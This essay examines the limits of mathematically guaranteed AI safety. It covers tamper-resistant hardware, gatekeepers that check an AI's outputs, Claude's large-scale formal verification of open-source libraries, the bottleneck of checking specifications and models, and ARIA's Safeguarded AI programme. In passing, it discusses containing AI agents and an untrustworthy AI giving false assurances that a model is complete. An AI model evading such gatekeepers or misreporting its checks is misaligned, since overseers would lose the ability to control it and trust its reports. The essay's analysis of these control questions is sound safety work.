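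Devices that have to resist tampering by their owners are a harder case, and much of Tegmark and Omohundro's plan depends on them. The owner of a chip that runs only approved programs can open it, heat it, or disturb its power supply. A designer might add sensors that erase the secret keys when they detect tampering. She could then prove that detection always leads to erasure, but she would have to assume that the sensors detect every kind of tampering, including kinds that nobody has invented yet. After Rowhammer, it would be unwise to treat the chip's security as a law of nature. Like any assumption about an adversary's skill, hers needs a date and a list of the attacks that have failed.

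### An AI that acts freely in society

A general-purpose assistant acts mainly by telling people things. Proving a limit on the harm it can cause therefore requires a world model that predicts what people will do with its answers. The same explanation of a poison could help a nurse or a murderer, and a true statement can mislead millions of people if someone removes its context. If the modellers cautiously assume that readers might do anything in response to any text, only an AI that says nothing can be proved safe.

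The engineer could try to use probabilities instead, but they would be very hard to check. Suppose she wants to be 95% confident that an AI system has less than a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. By the 3/N rule for tests without a failure, she would need about 300 years of use without a catastrophe, during which neither the AI nor society changed. Smaller accidents happen more often and would provide more data, but she would need a theory of how they relate to catastrophes. The probability therefore has to come from the model, and nobody has a model of society good enough to estimate it.

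Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the AI did nothing. This avoids blaming the AI for disasters that would have happened anyway. But it doesn't make the modelling easier, because the engineer has to predict what would happen to society both with the AI's actions and without them.

A better reply is that nobody has to let a powerful AI act freely. A gatekeeper could restrict it to tasks with good models, such as balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid, and check each output before it takes effect. The engineer then has to model only the grid. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that this would last. Explicit software probably can't compete with machine learning at the things machine learning does best. And a tool that only answers questions becomes an agent once somebody repeatedly asks it what to do next and automatically carries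 out the answers. An engineer could put a verified boundary around that loop too, but only if the person who builds the loop agrees.

Careful modelling is nowhere near enough to guarantee the safety of an AI that acts freely in society. A developer who claims to have such a guarantee has almost certainly proved a much weaker claim.

### 123 libraries in a few weeks

The dispute began when proofs about real software were rare and took a lot of work. Verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

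The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software with generated inputs. Each library already had small test programs that pass it an input and watch for trouble. The project turned these tests into theorems:

1. Take a test program and compile it for RISC-V, a family of processors with an openly published instruction set.
2. State the expected result as a property of the machine code: for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed check.
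3. Have Claude write a proof, and have the proof checker Rocq check it.
4. If the program has a bug that makes the property false, have Claude repair the program and prove the property for the repaired version.

This succeeded for 239 test programs. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), and RBC-Ukraine reports that a typical proof had about 600,000. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs below 64 MB, so testing could not establish what the proofs do. One of the bugs, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory.

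Comparing the new work with seL4 makes it look better than it is, because Claude's theorems are much weaker. The seL4 proofs show that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of Claude's theorems show little more than that a program doesn't crash. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy such a theorem, unless the test program also checked the picture.

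The model also covers only programs with a single thread and all their code in one file, running on a RISC-V processor with a simplified Linux and a fixed amount of memory. Most servers and laptops use x86 or ARM processors, and the proofs don't cover the different machine code that a compiler produces for them. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar effort for x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. EconoTimes notes that the 123 libraries may still have other bugs.

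Even so, verification costs have fallen, including in other projects. Inc. Russia reports that a university team's AI tool verified the protocol of the messaging app Signal in half a day for less than $500, a job that had previously taken three specialists five months.

### Checking the model becomes the bottleneck

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that AI is well suited to writing proofs because the checker rejects every invalid proof, so a language model that makes things up can just try again. But the checker can't detect a false description of the world.

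Suppose a project needs 80 weeks for proofs and 20 for checking the specification and the model. If AI makes the proofs 100 times faster, the project takes 20.8 weeks, and 96% of that is checking. Even instant proofs would save less than another week, so a manager who wants to go faster will be tempted to cut the checking.

Tegmark and Omohundro divided the work into four steps: discover an algorithm, specify what the code must do, write the code, and prove that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered writing the code and proving it correct the really hard steps, and wanted humans to stay in charge of the specification with help from AI. They were right that AI would soon make the proofs much easier. But none of their four steps is to check that the model of the machine and its surroundings is accurate.

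When many theorems rely on the same model, the work of checking it doesn't have to be repeated for each one. All 239 of Claude's theorems are about programs on a shared model of RISC-V and Linux, so one careful comparison of that model with real machines would support every theorem. The risk is also shared, since an error in the model could undermine them all.

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, illustrates the work that remains. It produces a cryptographic proof that a given AI model generated a particular reply, so a customer can tell whether the provider has secretly substituted a cheaper one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the system exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and the code that runs. The team has proved theorems about the protocol but doesn't promise that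 the three versions agree. People have to read the Lean statements themselves, and the team has published a visual guide to help them.

According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson of the testing company Antithesis says the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more flaws in the verified code with its own tests. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

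### Can AI check the model too?

AI can help with this. If an AI reports that a model is wrong and gives an example, an engineer can check the report by running the example, but a report that the model is complete gives the engineer nothing to run. Engineers can therefore use even an untrustworthy AI to look for mismatches, but they shouldn't rely on its assurance that there are none.

Anthropic tested something close to this skill. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes 21 known logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule it is supposed to follow, often one that nobody has written down. The researchers told Claude Mythos 5 the rule in some runs and had it infer the rule from the source code in others.

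| Method | Bugs found when told the rule | Bugs found when inferring the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the code as an agent | 20 | 11 |
| Writing an informal proof that the code is correct | 21 | 8 |

The model found nearly every bug once it had the rule, but missed about half without it. Working out what ought to be true was therefore the hard part, as it is for people who write specifications.

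Newer models found more bugs when they had to infer the rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain some of this improvement, because recent models could recall most of the bugs that became public before 2025. But on the nine bugs that no model recalled, the score still rose from zero to five.

The same method found new flaws in software that many proofs assume is correct. One was in Caliptra, a chip component meant to let only approved firmware run. Others were in the Rust compiler and the part of Linux that checks small programs before the kernel runs them. Finding such flaws is a very useful form of model validation.

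Rules are easier to infer from source code than from physical effects such as friction, because programmers leave clues to their intentions in names, comments and tests. For a physical device, an AI can suggest experiments, but somebody has to carry them out. Those experiments matter more if the same AI wrote both the model and its tests, as Dubray's payment software showed.

According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that using AI to write specifications can give developers a false sense of security. Ammann lists a related worry among the programme's open questions, that the value of AI's help still depends on how reliable and well aligned the AI is. This matters a lot for judging whether a model has left something out, though it hardly matters for proofs.

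### Safeguarded AI changes course

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees, and to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. The plan had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, specialised AI systems to use the tools, and applications.

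ARIA dropped the second part first. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple recalled realising, shortly before applications for its main phase closed, that he would probably fund none of them. General-purpose AI was improving so quickly that he expected it to gain most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for this part to the tools.

The programme has since dropped a planned second round of physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It is now spending £22 million on eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser.

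ARIA attributes this to changed circumstances, not to a failure of world models. AI progressed faster than expected, and powerful AI with dangerous uses became openly available, which the original plan had assumed might not happen. Ammann also judges that the world is now less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. ARIA still hopes to extend the programme to power grids, medical devices and other physical systems later.

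The change means that the best-funded attempt to build these guarantees is concentrating on the narrow software boundary, where the case for them is strongest. Because the programme is due to end in late 2027, it may not produce much evidence about anything wider. Ammann's plan also includes the critics' main point, in different terms. As proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the money goes on tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

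The physical projects that ARIA had already funded will run to their scheduled end. One of them, on drug supply chains, began with interviews of more than 80 people in the industry, because only they knew much of what the model needed to contain.
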